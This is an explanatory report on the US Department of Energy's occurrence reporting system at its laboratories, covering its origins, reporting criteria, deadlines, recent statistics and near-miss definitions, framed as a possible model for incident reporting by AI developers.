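# Occurrence reporting and lessons learned at US Department of Energy laboratories, and what they show for AI developers

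## The laboratories, their contractors and the origin of occurrence reporting

Since 1990, the US Department of Energy (DOE) has collected reports of accidents, control failures and near misses at its laboratories and nuclear plants in a central database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System (ORPS). In DOE's usage, an occurrence is an event or condition that harms, or could harm, people, property, the environment or DOE's mission, and that meets one of a list of reporting criteria. It can be an event such as a burst pipe or a condition such as a mistake found in an old safety calculation. According to the DOE training slides *General Occurrence Reporting Training* (Ruocco, 2018), DOE had received over 72,000 reports by 1 August 2018. That is roughly 2,600 a year. Only authorized users with a need to know can search the database.

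Most of the people who write the reports do not work for DOE, and the reporting system is hard to understand without knowing who employs them.

### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

DOE owns its laboratories and plants but hires outside organizations to run most of them, usually under a management and operating contract. The contractor, which may be a company, university or consortium, runs a whole laboratory or plant, employing the staff and managing the daily work, while the site and its mission remain the government's. In 2003 the University of California ran Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a nuclear weapons laboratory, under such a contract. The chemical company DuPont ran the reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for warheads, from the 1950s until Westinghouse took over on 1 April 1989, according to the General Accounting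 Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

DOE sets rules for these sites mainly through directives, of which the binding kind is the order. An order applies directly to DOE's own offices. It reaches a contractor by a longer route, which the Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), also known by its number DOE O 232.2A, illustrates. Attached to the order was a Contractor Requirements Document, a separate statement of what contractors had to do. The head of each DOE field office identified the contracts that needed it and told the contracting officer, who wrote it into them. The contractor then had to pass the requirements down to its subcontractors as far as compliance demanded. Without that document or its requirements in the contract, the order did not bind the contractor. (Federal regulations, such as DOE's worker safety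 rule, are different: they bind contractors as law.)

When DOE cancels an order, a contractor with the old requirements in its contract must keep following them until the parties amend the contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives that bind the particle physics laboratory's operator, now marks DOE O 232.2A as "removed", with the date 18 August 2026. DOE had just revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Whether the old occurrence rules still bind another laboratory depends on its contract.

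### From the worker to headquarters

The Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (DOE O 232.1, 1995), an earlier version of the order, set out the chain of reporting. Facility staff first had to make the place safe, then tell the facility manager and record what had happened. The facility manager, who is directly responsible for running the facility and works for the contractor at a contractor-run site, had to be available at all times, in person or through a deputy. The manager categorized the event by deciding which criterion it met. If it was serious, the manager told the Facility Representative, a DOE employee who watches the contractor's daily operations, within hours.

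The report then went to DOE's Facility Representative, who informed the head of the field office, checked the contractor's account of causes and remedies, and approved or rejected the final report. A program manager at headquarters then reviewed it for a second approval, which headquarters could delegate for less serious events. Unresolved disputes went to the senior official in charge of the program and, if necessary, to the Secretary of Energy. By 2017 DOE required much less review. The Facility Representative still received notice of every occurrence but had to approve final reports only for the most serious grade.

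A laboratory had some freedom in filling the roles. LLNL (2003) treated its entire site as one facility and made the laboratory director the facility manager. A duty officer, on call around the clock, helped line managers categorize events and sent the notices to DOE. The associate director in charge of the affected area determined the causes and tracked the corrective actions, which were meant to prevent a recurrence. For a vehicle accident, the associate director over the driver's program was responsible for the first report.

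At all these sites, the organization that had the problem was the first to judge whether it had to be reported. Under Berkeley Lab's safety manual, for example, the laboratory determines whether an event meets DOE's criteria and, if so, notifies DOE and files a report. A Facility Representative might notice an event independently, but if the contractor decided that the event did not qualify, headquarters had nothing in ORPS to review. DOE had learned how much could go unreported at this step before it built ORPS.

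### Why DOE built a central system

DOE already had an Unusual Occurrence Reporting program before 1990, and Savannah River had kept its own formal system for reactor incidents since 1967. The pressure for a better system came from a series of disclosures in 1988 about how little of this information reached Washington.

On 7 August 1988 operators at Savannah River began restarting the P-reactor after a four-month shutdown. *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (Peach, 1988) gave Congress GAO's account of what followed. The reactor reached a self-sustaining chain reaction far from the point an engineer had predicted, and the discrepancy was about one and a half times the site's previous largest. Among other errors, the engineer had left out the effect of tritium decaying to helium-3 while the reactor was idle. The operators noticed the discrepancy and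 told their supervisor, and the engineer was in the control room for the discussion, but the start-up continued. Nobody told DuPont's management or DOE about the discrepancy at the time, and on 9 August the operators shut the reactor down because it could not maintain power.

DOE's local office approved another restart that same day based on DuPont's explanation, which it did not check independently. The reactor had a small power increase the next day, and DOE learned of it a day late. By then, local DOE officials had told DuPont that its threshold for reporting anomalies was too high, but they neither set a new one nor asked DuPont to propose one. The chairman of DOE's advisory committee on nuclear facility safety learned of the restart problems from a newspaper reporter. GAO concluded that the reactor had never been out of control and that nobody had been in danger. Peach was bothered instead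 by the question of whether DOE or its contractors really controlled the site.

Other records came out that autumn. *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* (Goodwin and Powell, 1988) described a 1985 memorandum in which a DuPont supervisor listed the 30 most significant reactor incidents at Savannah River since 1957, including a partial melting of fuel rods in 1970 and a power surge in 1960 at more than 12 times the rate considered safe. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had run the weapons plants before DOE, did not recall hearing about many of these incidents. The habit of secrecy in weapons work made it easier to keep quiet about them. Robert Seamans, who had led the agency that came between the commission and DOE, guessed that local managers might have feared worrying administrators, being blamed or frightening the neighbors.

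Remick (1988), in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, strongly denied that there had been a cover-up. Remick was vice chairman of the plant's reactor safety advisory committee and so not a neutral party, but the reply was specific. Remick wrote that Savannah River had sent DOE daily and monthly operations reports, and half-yearly reports of reactor incidents for 20 years. The list of 30 incidents came from an attempt to learn from past experience, which the committee itself had recommended, and the August "surge" was a 2 percent drift in power that an operator corrected within 20 seconds. Remick conceded that not everyone at DOE in Washington had known about the list. DuPont's chairman similarly said that the company had duly notified the regional federal offices.

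Both accounts are consistent with a contractor that did report events and local DOE offices that did not reliably pass the reports on. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) found that Savannah River staff had reported only 39 percent of significant reactor-related events to DOE headquarters under the old program. GAO gave four reasons: DOE oversaw the contractor poorly, DOE had no written procedure for checking whether the contractor's internal reporting met DOE requirements, the local plan lacked specific guidelines on what to report, and contractor staff left out events that they personally judged insignificant or of no interest to other sites.

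The last two reasons are related, since people without a clear list will use their own judgment. GAO therefore recommended that DOE specify more clearly which reactor events had to be reported to headquarters, and that its Savannah River office adopt written procedures for reviewing the contractor's internal reports.

Energy Secretary James Watkins had already called for a major overhaul in a notice of 5 September 1989. The new order, the Department of Energy's *DOE O 5000.3A, Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (1990), followed on 30 May 1990, and sites had until 30 August to put it into effect. DOE wanted the Secretary and lower-level managers to hear promptly about events that could hurt people, the environment, national security or, as the 1995 version put it, "the credibility of the Department". The concern about credibility is understandable after a summer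 in which a DOE adviser got the news from a reporter. DOE also wanted sites to learn from these events by finding root causes, correcting them and circulating the reports so that other facilities could avoid the same trouble.

The early results were poor, particularly on the second count. On 21 December 1990 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1990), an independent body that Congress had created to oversee the weapons plants, wrote to Watkins that the order could provide the framework for an effective system but that DOE was not implementing it effectively. Analyses came late and were too shallow to reveal root causes or trends. Sites did not track corrective actions closely, and no independent party verified that the actions were complete. High-priority reports did not get the attention they warranted. No one was screening the reports and compiling them into lessons for all of DOE's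 nuclear facilities. One week later DOE's Savannah River office issued the local instruction that GAO relied on when it marked its recommendations as implemented. The two judgments are compatible, because GAO was recording that DOE had issued the rules it asked for, while the Board was assessing how people applied them.

### The orders from 1990 to 2019

DOE rewrote the rules six times after 1990.

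| Directive | Approved | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| DOE 5000.3A | May 1990 | Founded the new reporting system |
| DOE 5000.3B | January 1993 | Replaced 5000.3A |
| DOE O 232.1 | September 1995 | Moved responsibility from the Office of Nuclear Energy to the safety office |
| DOE O 232.1A | July 1997 | Updated 232.1 |
| DOE M 231.1-2 (a manual) | August 2003 | Cut the criteria and added grades of significance |
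| DOE O 232.2 | August 2011 | Replaced the manual and two guides |
| DOE O 232.2A | January 2017 | Introduced three report levels; a minor change in October 2019 clarified that the order invoked no technical standards |

Ruocco identifies the changes made in 2003 and 2017 as the most significant. In 2003, as LLNL explained to its staff, DOE cut the number of criteria from 129 to 69 and raised the number of significance categories from three to six. Security incidents and dollar losses stopped being reportable as occurrences. Ruocco puts the resulting fall in reporting at about 25 percent. If the two figures describe the same change, DOE removed almost half the criteria but lost only a quarter of the reports, so the discarded criteria had produced fewer reports on average than those it kept. Because the criteria changed, counts from before and after 2003 do not measure the same thing, and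 a drop between them is not evidence that the laboratories became safer.

DOE gave a joint team of federal and contractor employees four months, from August to December 2016, to assess the old order and write a new one, which took effect on 1 October 2017. Contractors therefore helped write the rules under which they reported on themselves. The team kept both original purposes, notification and learning. The Office of Nuclear Energy later replaced the general order at its own facilities with the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025), which includes only notification in its objective.

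Two other DOE databases are easy to confuse with ORPS. DOE has used the Computerized Accident/Incident Reporting System (CAIRS) to collect records of work-related injuries and illnesses, whether or not they qualified as occurrences. Contractors use the Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS) to report their own breaches of DOE's nuclear safety and worker safety regulations, for which DOE can impose penalties.

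Writers on AI safety look at ORPS because separately managed research organizations have long had to report their failures and near misses to this one shared database. Some of these writers want AI developers to do something similar.

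## What had to be reported, at what level and how fast

From October 2017, DOE O 232.2A gave contractors 70 reporting criteria, each with a grade, and a set of deadlines. In a letter of 20 November published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signers ask DOE's acting inspector general to review the August 2026 changes to DOE's directives. They are concerned that the changes "eliminate standardized occurrence and injury reporting".

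### What counted as an occurrence

The order defined occurrences as all events or conditions that "adversely affect, or may adversely affect" people, property, the environment or the Department of Energy's mission. This definition did not mention the criteria. An event was something significant that happened in real time, while a condition could be as diffuse as a weakness in how managers ran a process.

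Taken literally, this covers almost anything that could go wrong at a laboratory. The 70 criteria narrowed it to a category that overlaps with several more familiar ideas but matches none of them.

Many occurrences harmed nobody, so they were not accidents in the ordinary sense. One criterion concerned criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. A contractor had to make a High-level report if it found that it had no documented controls to prevent a criticality accident, even though some undocumented barrier had so far prevented one.

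Many injuries did not count as occurrences. A broken leg met a criterion, but a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose did not. Injuries below the threshold still belonged in DOE's separate injury records.

Breaking a rule was neither necessary nor sufficient to make an event reportable. A wildfire that threatened a facility had to be reported even if nobody at the site had done anything wrong. A lapse in a nuclear facility's training program did not count as a violated hazard control, even if the facility's approved safety analysis cited the program.

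Finally, some anomalies were too small to report. The order's examples included a burned-out indicator light on a radiation monitor that still detects radiation and sounds its alarm, and an instrument that has drifted out of calibration in the safe direction. A false alarm from electronic noise did not count either. Laboratories could still track such events themselves, so an event missing from ORPS may have been recorded elsewhere. Berkeley Lab, for example, typically treated an event that met no DOE criterion as a "site" or "subORPS" event and recorded it to look for trends.

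### The ten groups and three levels

DOE sorted the criteria into ten groups and gave every criterion a fixed report level: High, Low or Informational.

| Group | High / Low / Informational criteria | One criterion from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operational emergencies | 1 / 0 / 0 | An operational emergency, as DOE's emergency order defines it (High) |
| 2. Personnel safety and health | 8 / 4 / 2 | A single event that puts three or more people in hospital as in-patients (High) |
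| 3. Nuclear safety basis | 5 / 3 / 1 | Discovery of enough radioactive material to take a nuclear facility above its approved hazard category (High) |
| 4. Facility status | 2 / 4 / 4 | Discovery of a suspect or counterfeit part in a nuclear facility's safety system (Low) |
| 5. Environmental | 2 / 1 / 3 | A release of more than 100 gallons of oil (Informational) |
| 6. Contamination and radiation control | 8 / 5 / 1 | Radioactive contamination on a person or ordinary clothing on site, at more than 10 times the regulatory value (Low) |
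| 7. Nuclear explosive safety | 2 / 1 / 0 | Damage to a nuclear explosive that creates a credible safety threat (High) |
| 8. Packaging and transportation | 1 / 3 / 5 | A commercial carrier's unauthorized departure from the route DOE set for a hazardous shipment (Informational) |
| 9. Noncompliance notifications | 0 / 0 / 1 | A written notice from an outside regulator that the site is not meeting a requirement (Informational) |
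| 10. Management concerns and issues | 0 / 0 / 3 | A near miss in which mainly luck prevented a reportable injury (Informational) |
| Total | 29 / 21 / 20 | |

Few sites could have used the whole list. Berkeley Lab, which has no nuclear facilities or nuclear explosives, marked 20 of the 70 criteria as not applicable. It also added a criterion of its own, at the Low level, for any spill of firefighting foam containing PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The order allowed such additions as long as the contractor kept everything DOE required.

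DOE described the levels in general terms. The High level covered events that harmed people or the environment, breaches of regulations that could have caused harm, threats to the mission that needed prompt action, and degraded safety that required managers to change normal operations. The Low level covered lesser injuries, releases, equipment damage and hazardous circumstances. The Informational level covered other safety, environmental or mission concerns and events other sites might learn from.

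Managers did not have to weigh each event against these descriptions, because each criterion came with a set level. This made grading quick and presumably more consistent between sites. It also produced some odd rankings. A mild electric shock to a worker led to a High report, while a leg broken in a fall led to a Low one unless the worker was in hospital for five days or more. Ruocco said the levels reflected perceived risk, which helps explain this ranking, because a shock that only stings a thumb could have killed if the current had taken a different path through the body.

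When staff could measure a hazard, the reporting level often depended on the amount. Recent radioactive contamination outside the areas set aside for it was rated Low if it exceeded 10 times the value in DOE's radiation protection rule, and High if it exceeded 100 times that value. Exposure to a chemical above the worker safety limit was rated Low, or High if it exceeded 10 times the limit or the concentration was immediately dangerous to life.

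When one event met several criteria, the contractor had to record all of them and follow the deadlines for the highest-level one. Ruocco's training slides gave the example of a grass fire that started about three miles from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository for nuclear waste in New Mexico. The fire came within 300 yards of the plant. Managers declared an emergency and evacuated the site, and two of the plant's firefighters suffered second-degree burns over 10 percent of their bodies. The event met four criteria: the emergency (High), the burns (Low), the wildfire (Informational) and the likely public concern (Informational). It was therefore one High report, though a count of criteria would have included it four times.

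DOE's program offices, the headquarters offices that fund and oversee groups of sites, could decide which Informational reports had to go into ORPS and which could stay in a laboratory's own system. Berkeley Lab could leave an Informational event out of ORPS if it was unlikely to teach other sites anything and the local DOE office agreed. Near misses were at this level, so ORPS could lack some of the events that DOE had singled out as useful for learning.

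### The steps and the deadlines

Once staff had made the facility safe, the contractor worked through a series of deadlines, some of which depended on the report level.

| Step | Deadline runs from | High | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorize the event | Discovery | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Notify the Facility Representative | Categorization | 2 hours | 2 hours | Close of next business day |
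| Submit a written report to ORPS | Categorization | Close of second business day | 10 business days | 10 business days |
| Submit a final report | Categorization | 60 calendar days | The written report was also the final one | The written report was also the final one |
| DOE review of the final report | Final report | 14 calendar days | Local procedures | Local procedures |
| Resubmit after a rejection | Rejection | 21 calendar days | Local procedures | Local procedures |

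DOE qualified the deadlines for categorization, notification and the written reports with the words "or as soon thereafter as reasonably possible", so contractors were expected to meet them but could miss one with a good reason.

Reporting deadlines ran from the moment of discovery, which the order defined as when facility staff became aware of the event or condition, and explicitly not when somebody decided that it was reportable. Otherwise, a contractor could have debated that question for a week and still reported on time. Ruocco's slides applied this definition more leniently in two scenarios. In one, an operator notices an unusual puddle in a hallway, gets distracted and only later tells a supervisor, who finds a leak in a system on which the facility's safety analysis relies. Discovery comes when the supervisor realizes that the leak is in such a system. In the other, an operator sees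 the level fall in Tank 2 during a transfer from Tank 1 to Tank 3, and discovery comes when the supervisor works out that the wrong tank is draining.

The slides also changed the order's "facility staff" to "knowledgeable facility staff". This is fair to an operator who could not have known what the puddle meant. But it also meant that the time between noticing a problem and understanding it did not count against the deadline, and this delay can be the most dangerous part of an event.

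Contractors had two hours to categorize an occurrence, so they often had to decide with incomplete facts. Ruocco advised them to assume the more serious possibility when the facts were unclear and to lower the grade later if necessary. The order required them to reconsider the category as information came in, and to notify the Facility Representative again if the category changed or conditions got worse.

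The first notification briefly stated the criteria, the location, what had happened and when staff discovered it, the effect on operations and the immediate response. The written report had to make sense to a general reader and give quantities where possible. For example, if contamination had exceeded the limit, the contractor had to say by how much.

The contractor then investigated under its own procedures, in proportion to the event's significance. For High reports, DOE required it to submit any causes it had identified, the corrective actions and the results of any search for the same problem elsewhere. It could leave these fields blank for Low and Informational reports. Since nine out of ten reports in recent years were Low or Informational, DOE could receive most reports with no explanation of why the event happened. Researchers using ORPS can therefore say much more about what went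 wrong at the laboratories than about why.

Before a High report could be closed, the Facility Representative had to check the final version and either approve it or reject it with a reason. If the contractor could not fix a rejected report within 21 days, it had to explain the delay and propose a new date. The Facility Representative approved reports that complied with the order, but the order set no standard for how deep the analysis had to go and left that to the contractor's local procedures.

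ORPS was open only to authorized users, but DOE automatically released final reports to the public, and by 2018 it had a public dashboard with reports going back to 2005. Because of this public release, the reports could not contain classified or other controlled information. If an occurrence involved classified matters, the contractor had to submit a version with the classified information removed by the same deadline.

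### A shock from a frayed cord

In one of Ruocco's training cases, an operator plugs in an electric fan and feels a mild shock in the right thumb. The operator tells management immediately, sees the site nurse and goes back to work. Staff find that the fan's cord is frayed and take the fan out of service.

Suppose this happens at 9:00 on Monday 4 June 2018. The contractor has until 11:00 to categorize the event. It falls under criterion 2D(1) (group 2, subgroup D, item 1), which covers any unexpected personal contact with a hazardous energy source, such as a live circuit. The criterion applies whether or not anyone is injured, and its level is High.

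If the manager decides this at 10:00, the Facility Representative must hear about it by noon. A written report is due in ORPS by the close of business on Wednesday 6 June, and the final report by Friday 3 August. In the meantime, the contractor would want to find out how a fan with a frayed cord had stayed in use and whether there were others like it. If the contractor submits the final report on the last day, the Facility Representative has until 17 August to approve or reject it. If the Facility Representative rejects it that day, the contractor has until 7 September to submit a better version, so the report on this minor injury could stay open for three months.

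If the operator had seen the exposed wire but not touched it, the event would probably have counted as the discovery of an uncontrolled energy source. Contractors had ten business days to file a Low report on such a discovery and did not have to give its causes.

The contractor did not have to report a live wire under this criterion if an electrician found it while checking that a circuit was dead, before anyone had authorized the work. DOE included this exception in both the 2011 and 2017 orders. The exception is reasonable because the check is a safeguard and it worked. But it means that ORPS cannot show how often workers find power in circuits that should be dead, which would be a useful warning sign.

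### Four hard cases

Most criteria had a measurable threshold, and Berkeley Lab told its staff that this made categorization straightforward. But in borderline cases, two sites could easily treat the same event differently. DOE had long worried about this. Its *Approved Interpretation Guidance for DOE M 232.1-1A*, which explained a manual accompanying an earlier order, called consistent reporting essential for finding trends across DOE sites.

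The Department of Energy's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions on DOE O 232.2* (2013) shows what contractors found hard under the order that preceded DOE O 232.2A. Most of the questions came from the Energy Facility Contractors Group, an association of the companies and laboratories required to report, which submitted them between February and October 2012. DOE published 30 pages of answers in December 2013. The group's task force helped develop and review the answers, so contractors influenced how the criteria were interpreted as well as their content.

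#### A typing error on a safety tag

Before workers service a machine, they lock its power source in the off position and attach a warning tag, a procedure called lockout/tagout. The 2011 order made any failure to follow the prescribed procedure reportable. Contractors asked whether this included a typing error on the tag.

DOE answered that an administrative error did not have to be reported if it had no effect on the isolation of the energy. It was reportable if it could have led to contact with a live source, as when somebody put the lock in the wrong place or left a worker off the log sheet. In 2017 DOE wrote this test into the criterion, limiting it to failures that could expose a worker to uncontrolled energy.

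Under the 2013 answers, a procedure was "prescribed" only if DOE's worker safety regulation required it, so any steps a laboratory added locally did not count. A laboratory could therefore write stricter rules for itself without having to report every breach of them. The 2017 order kept the word "prescribed" but did not define it.

#### A small fire that the fire watch puts out

In 2013 DOE did not require sites to report "anticipated" fires, meaning those for which a site had specific plans and trained staff. A burning drum in a waste cleanup project could count as anticipated if the safety documents covered it. Welding and cutting can also ignite nearby material, so a worker known as a fire watch stands by to put out any flames. A fire that broke out during this work was reportable even if the fire watch put it out, because nobody had fully anticipated it.

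Ruocco taught the opposite in 2018, that the contractor should report the fire if somebody other than the fire watch extinguished it. This implies that if the fire watch put it out, the contractor did not need to report it. The 2017 order does not mention welding or fire watches. It defines a fire as unplanned, destructive and uncontrolled burning, the definition DOE had already used in 2013. The same small fire no longer had to be reported to ORPS because DOE changed its interpretation, and a reader comparing the two orders would not see the change.

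#### An injury that looks worse later

Lawrence Livermore asked what to do if an injury's first diagnosis was not reportable but the final one, months later, was. DOE replied that the criterion referred to the first diagnosis and treatment, and that for fractures, torn ligaments, concussions and similar injuries it covered diagnoses made within 21 days of the event. DOE and the contractors' task force had agreed on this limit so that reports would be timely.

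There was an exception if doctors had misread the first tests or did further evaluations that changed the treatment. In 2013 DOE wrote that the contractor "may" then need to reconsider whether to report. In 2017 it moved the 21-day rule into the order and changed "may" to "will". Slowly developing conditions still fitted badly into a system designed around sudden events. Carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, was not reportable as an injury under the 2013 answers unless it put somebody in hospital for more than 48 hours.

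#### A safety system that fails within the permitted limits

A nuclear facility's operating rules often allow it to keep running with a safety system out of action, as long as staff take certain steps and finish the repair by a deadline. Contractors asked whether they had to report such a failure if they had met every condition.

DOE required a report even when the rules allowed the facility to keep operating, because the system had still been unable to do its job and DOE wanted to know how often this happened across its sites. The 2017 order repeated the point in a note to the criterion. Its definitions excluded the temporary loss of one component when backup components were still working and the facility remained within its approved safety limits. A site might therefore have nothing to report if one of two pumps failed, but it had to report the failure of both, even if it had complied with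 every rule.

This is the clearest case in which a contractor had to report on itself without having done anything wrong. The criterion also greatly affected DOE's annual totals.

### The reports of 2022 to 2025

The Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) gives the most recent figures. Federal fiscal years run from October to September.

| Fiscal year | High | Low | Informational | Total |
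|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 538 | 328 | 947 |
| 2023 | 97 | 637 | 370 | 1,104 |
| 2024 | 94 | 636 | 329 | 1,059 |
| 2025 | 97 | 498 | 322 | 917 |
| All four years | 369 (9.2%) | 2,309 (57.3%) | 1,349 (33.5%) | 4,027 |

Sites filed an average of about 1,000 reports a year, less than half the average up to 2018, though the criteria had changed. Criteria at the High level made up 41 percent of the list but produced 9 percent of the reports. DOE points out that informational events were probably more common than their share of reports suggests, because sites could keep many of them in local systems.

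The largest group was personnel safety and health, which appeared in 35.9 percent of reports. Just over half of these involved hazardous energy such as live circuits. Management concerns and near misses appeared in 26.0 percent, and facility status in 22.0 percent. The ten groups' shares total slightly more than 100 percent because one report can fall into several groups.

Faults at one site may explain part of the rise in reports in 2023, so the yearly totals may not show that safety got worse that year and then improved. The total rose by 157 between 2022 and 2023. Reports of degraded safety systems at nuclear facilities, the subject of the last hard case, rose by 71, from 195 to 266, and made up almost half of the increase. DOE found that the rise in this category coincided with a significant cluster of reports from one site about faults in a fire protection system on which the site's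 safety analysis relied. DOE did not give the size of the cluster, so its exact contribution is uncertain. Most of the rest of the increase came from personnel safety, where reports rose by 61.

The later decline is even more concentrated. From 2023 to 2025 the total fell by 187, and reports of degraded safety systems fell by 168, to 98. Without this category, which includes a large cluster at one site, roughly 750 reports remain for 2022, 840 for 2023, 880 for 2024 and 820 for 2025. (The figures are approximate because some reports met several criteria.) On this count, the laboratories and plants filed more reports in 2025 than in 2022, whereas the official total for the department fell.

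DOE warned its managers against treating report totals as a measure of performance. It noted that the data do not show why events happen, and that the number of reports depends on how much work a site does, how dangerous the work is and how readily people report. It recommended dividing the counts by a measure such as hours worked before comparing organizations.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, accounted for 1,814 of the reports, and the Office of Science, which oversees research laboratories such as Berkeley Lab and Fermilab, accounted for 519. The two offices differ in size and in the hazards they manage, and a laboratory without nuclear facilities cannot file reports under many of the criteria, so these counts don't show that the research laboratories were more than three times as safe.

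The High reports are probably the best series to watch, because a site could not keep them in its local system. They rose from 81 in 2022 to 97 in 2023 and then hardly moved, even as the total fell by 17 percent. But the numbers are small enough that, if such events happen independently and at a constant rate, two successive years averaging about 90 will often differ by 16 or more by chance. The four years of High reports are therefore compatible with no change in safety or with a modest change in either direction.

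## Near misses and management concerns

Serious events are rare, so many industries also collect reports of near misses, which they expect to be more common than accidents and to give earlier warning. DOE put near misses in Group 10, the last group of criteria in DOE O 232.2A, along with other events that managers thought worth reporting.

### How DOE defined a near miss

In DOE O 232.2A, the Department of Energy defined a near miss more narrowly than the everyday sense of an event that could have done harm but did not. The harm avoided had to be a reportable injury, such as a broken leg. Something had to have "physically happened that was unexpected or unintended". There also had to be no barrier that could have prevented the injury, so that "happenstance" was the main reason it did not occur.

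A barrier was any physical or administrative control that separated a person from a hazard. Because hard hats, alarms, written procedures and supervision all qualified, many things could disqualify an event from counting as a near miss.

The Department of Energy's 2011 order, DOE O 232.2, had a much wider definition.

| | 2011 order | 2017 order |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | Any reportable event | A reportable injury |
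| Unexpected physical event | Enough by itself | Necessary |
| Barriers that prevented the harm | None or one | None |
| Grade | Category 1, 2 or 3, depending on the risk | Always Informational |

In 2013 the Department of Energy confirmed that the older definition applied to all the reporting criteria. A chemical spill that almost reached a river could therefore have been a near miss under the 2011 order, but could be one under the 2017 order only if it had also nearly injured somebody.

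DOE kept a test for nuclear criticality based on the number of remaining barriers. A contractor had to make a High report if it had lost so many documented controls that losing one more could allow an accidental chain reaction.

The change in grade also affected how much DOE could learn from near misses. Under the 2011 order, the final report on a near miss had to give its causes and the corrective actions. From 2017, DOE required neither, as with other Informational reports.

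### Three events under the two definitions

On 5 September 2018 a hoist rope failed at a construction site at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. A 7,000-pound steel column fell and hit other steelwork but hurt nobody. *The Importance of Reporting Near Misses* (Department of Energy, 2019) uses this as an example. Under the 2017 definition, the fall was a near miss if the workers merely happened to be standing somewhere else, but not if a barricade had kept them out of the area, because then a barrier would have prevented the injury. Under the 2011 definition it would have counted either way.

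Suppose an operator opens the wrong valve and a colleague making a second check closes it before anything escapes. This was not a near miss under the 2017 order, because the second check is an administrative barrier and it worked. It was a near miss under the 2011 order if the check was all that prevented a reportable leak. (If liquid had already flowed into the wrong tank and affected safety, a different criterion would have required a Low report.) Under the 2017 order, a laboratory could therefore rely on the second check every week without having to report a near miss.

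An unsafe condition found before work began also fell outside the 2017 definition, because nothing had physically happened. At DOE's Idaho cleanup site in October 2017, a worker raking asphalt tripped over a low concrete wall and fell about five feet into a drainage ditch, landing on the right shoulder and head. The worker returned to work with minor restrictions. The site reported a near miss and found that planners had not involved workers in the design or walked the area to look for hazards. If planners had noticed the unguarded drop on such a walk, their discovery would not have counted as a near miss. The 2011 wording was less clear on such discoveries, since it mentioned barriers that prevented "an event" without requiring anything to have physically happened.

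The Idaho case also shows that a near miss could involve an injury, as long as the injury was below the reporting threshold. The worker's hard hat stayed on during the fall, and the order counted protective equipment as a barrier, so a strict reader could have argued that this was not a near miss.

DOE did not apply its new definition strictly in its own examples. In one, from August 2017, a worker at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, found that the end cap was missing from a 277-volt heating wire. Electricians confirmed the next day that the conductors were exposed. DOE presented the discovery under the new definition, although no accident had begun and the definition took effect only later.

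### The criteria that rest on judgment

Group 10 had three criteria. The first, management concerns, covered events or conditions that met no other criterion but that the facility manager or line management considered significant for safety or of concern to their own or other facilities. Examples include a chemical reaction in a container of acid waste and a brass fitting that failed during a pressure test. The second covered near misses. The third covered events that could worry local officials, the press or the public, damage DOE's credibility, or lead to inquiries to headquarters.

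The Department of Energy had categories for near misses and "potential concerns" before 2017, in the tenth group of its 1997 rules. In 2025 the Office of Nuclear Energy dropped Group 10 from its own order.

The Department of Energy's review of fiscal years 2022 to 2025 gives these counts:

| Fiscal year | Management concerns | Near misses | Credibility and inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 184 | 74 | 0 |
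| 2023 | 182 | 78 | 3 |
| 2024 | 194 | 67 | 5 |
| 2025 | 190 | 69 | 3 |
| All four years | 750 | 288 | 11 |

Nearly three quarters of these reports were management concerns. They are the least standardized kind, because two managers could both follow the order and still disagree about whether an event was a concern.

The Department of Energy's *ORPS Group 10* (2025) gives a longer series. It covers eight fiscal years, from 2018 to 2025, although its introduction mentions six. Of the 7,462 reports in that time, 1,964 (26.3 percent) met a Group 10 criterion. They included 1,397 management concerns, 558 near misses and 17 reports about credibility, with a few reports meeting two criteria. DOE considered the credibility reports too few to analyze. Near misses stayed between 64 and 78 a year.

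Headquarters staff assign each report one main safety keyword. The most common in Group 10, with 536 reports, was "conduct of operations", which concerns how staff carry out and control daily work. In more than half of those reports, somebody had not followed a procedure. "Near miss" was second with 524, compared with 128 for equipment degradation. Among the near-miss reports, 38 percent also had a keyword for subcontractors and 32 percent had one for personnel error. DOE suggested further analysis of both. The keywords are weak evidence about causes because they describe what contractors wrote, often before anyone had investigated in depth.

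DOE also used machine learning software to group reports with similar wording and estimate whether each group was growing. Reports about lifting, fire safety, fume hoods and falling objects seemed to be increasing, while those about vehicles, waste and faulty doors seemed to be decreasing. DOE acknowledged that the software misses some related reports and includes some unrelated ones. The trends are also based on the number of reports, so an increase in lifting reports could simply mean that workers did more lifting.

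DOE concluded that Group 10 reporting makes its operations safer. Its analysis cannot establish this, because DOE did not compare later accidents at sites that reported many concerns with those at sites that reported few.

### The argument for collecting near misses

DOE called near misses a "free" opportunity to find and correct hazards. The argument has three premises: near misses have the same causes as accidents, they happen more often, and fixing those causes prevents accidents.

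Much of this reasoning goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents in the 1930s. He proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that injured nobody. Drawn with the major injury at the top, these numbers form the accident triangle, also called the safety triangle. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) distinguish the claim that the numbers form a triangle from the claim that minor and severe events have similar causes, which could be false even if the first claim is true.

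#### Do near misses share causes with accidents?

Research is mixed on whether minor and severe incidents have the same causes. Among the studies that Yorio and Moore review, Saloniemi and Oksanen found that causes differed by severity, while Wright and van der Schaaf found that they were consistent. Manuele, a prominent critic of Heinrich, argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from lesser incidents.

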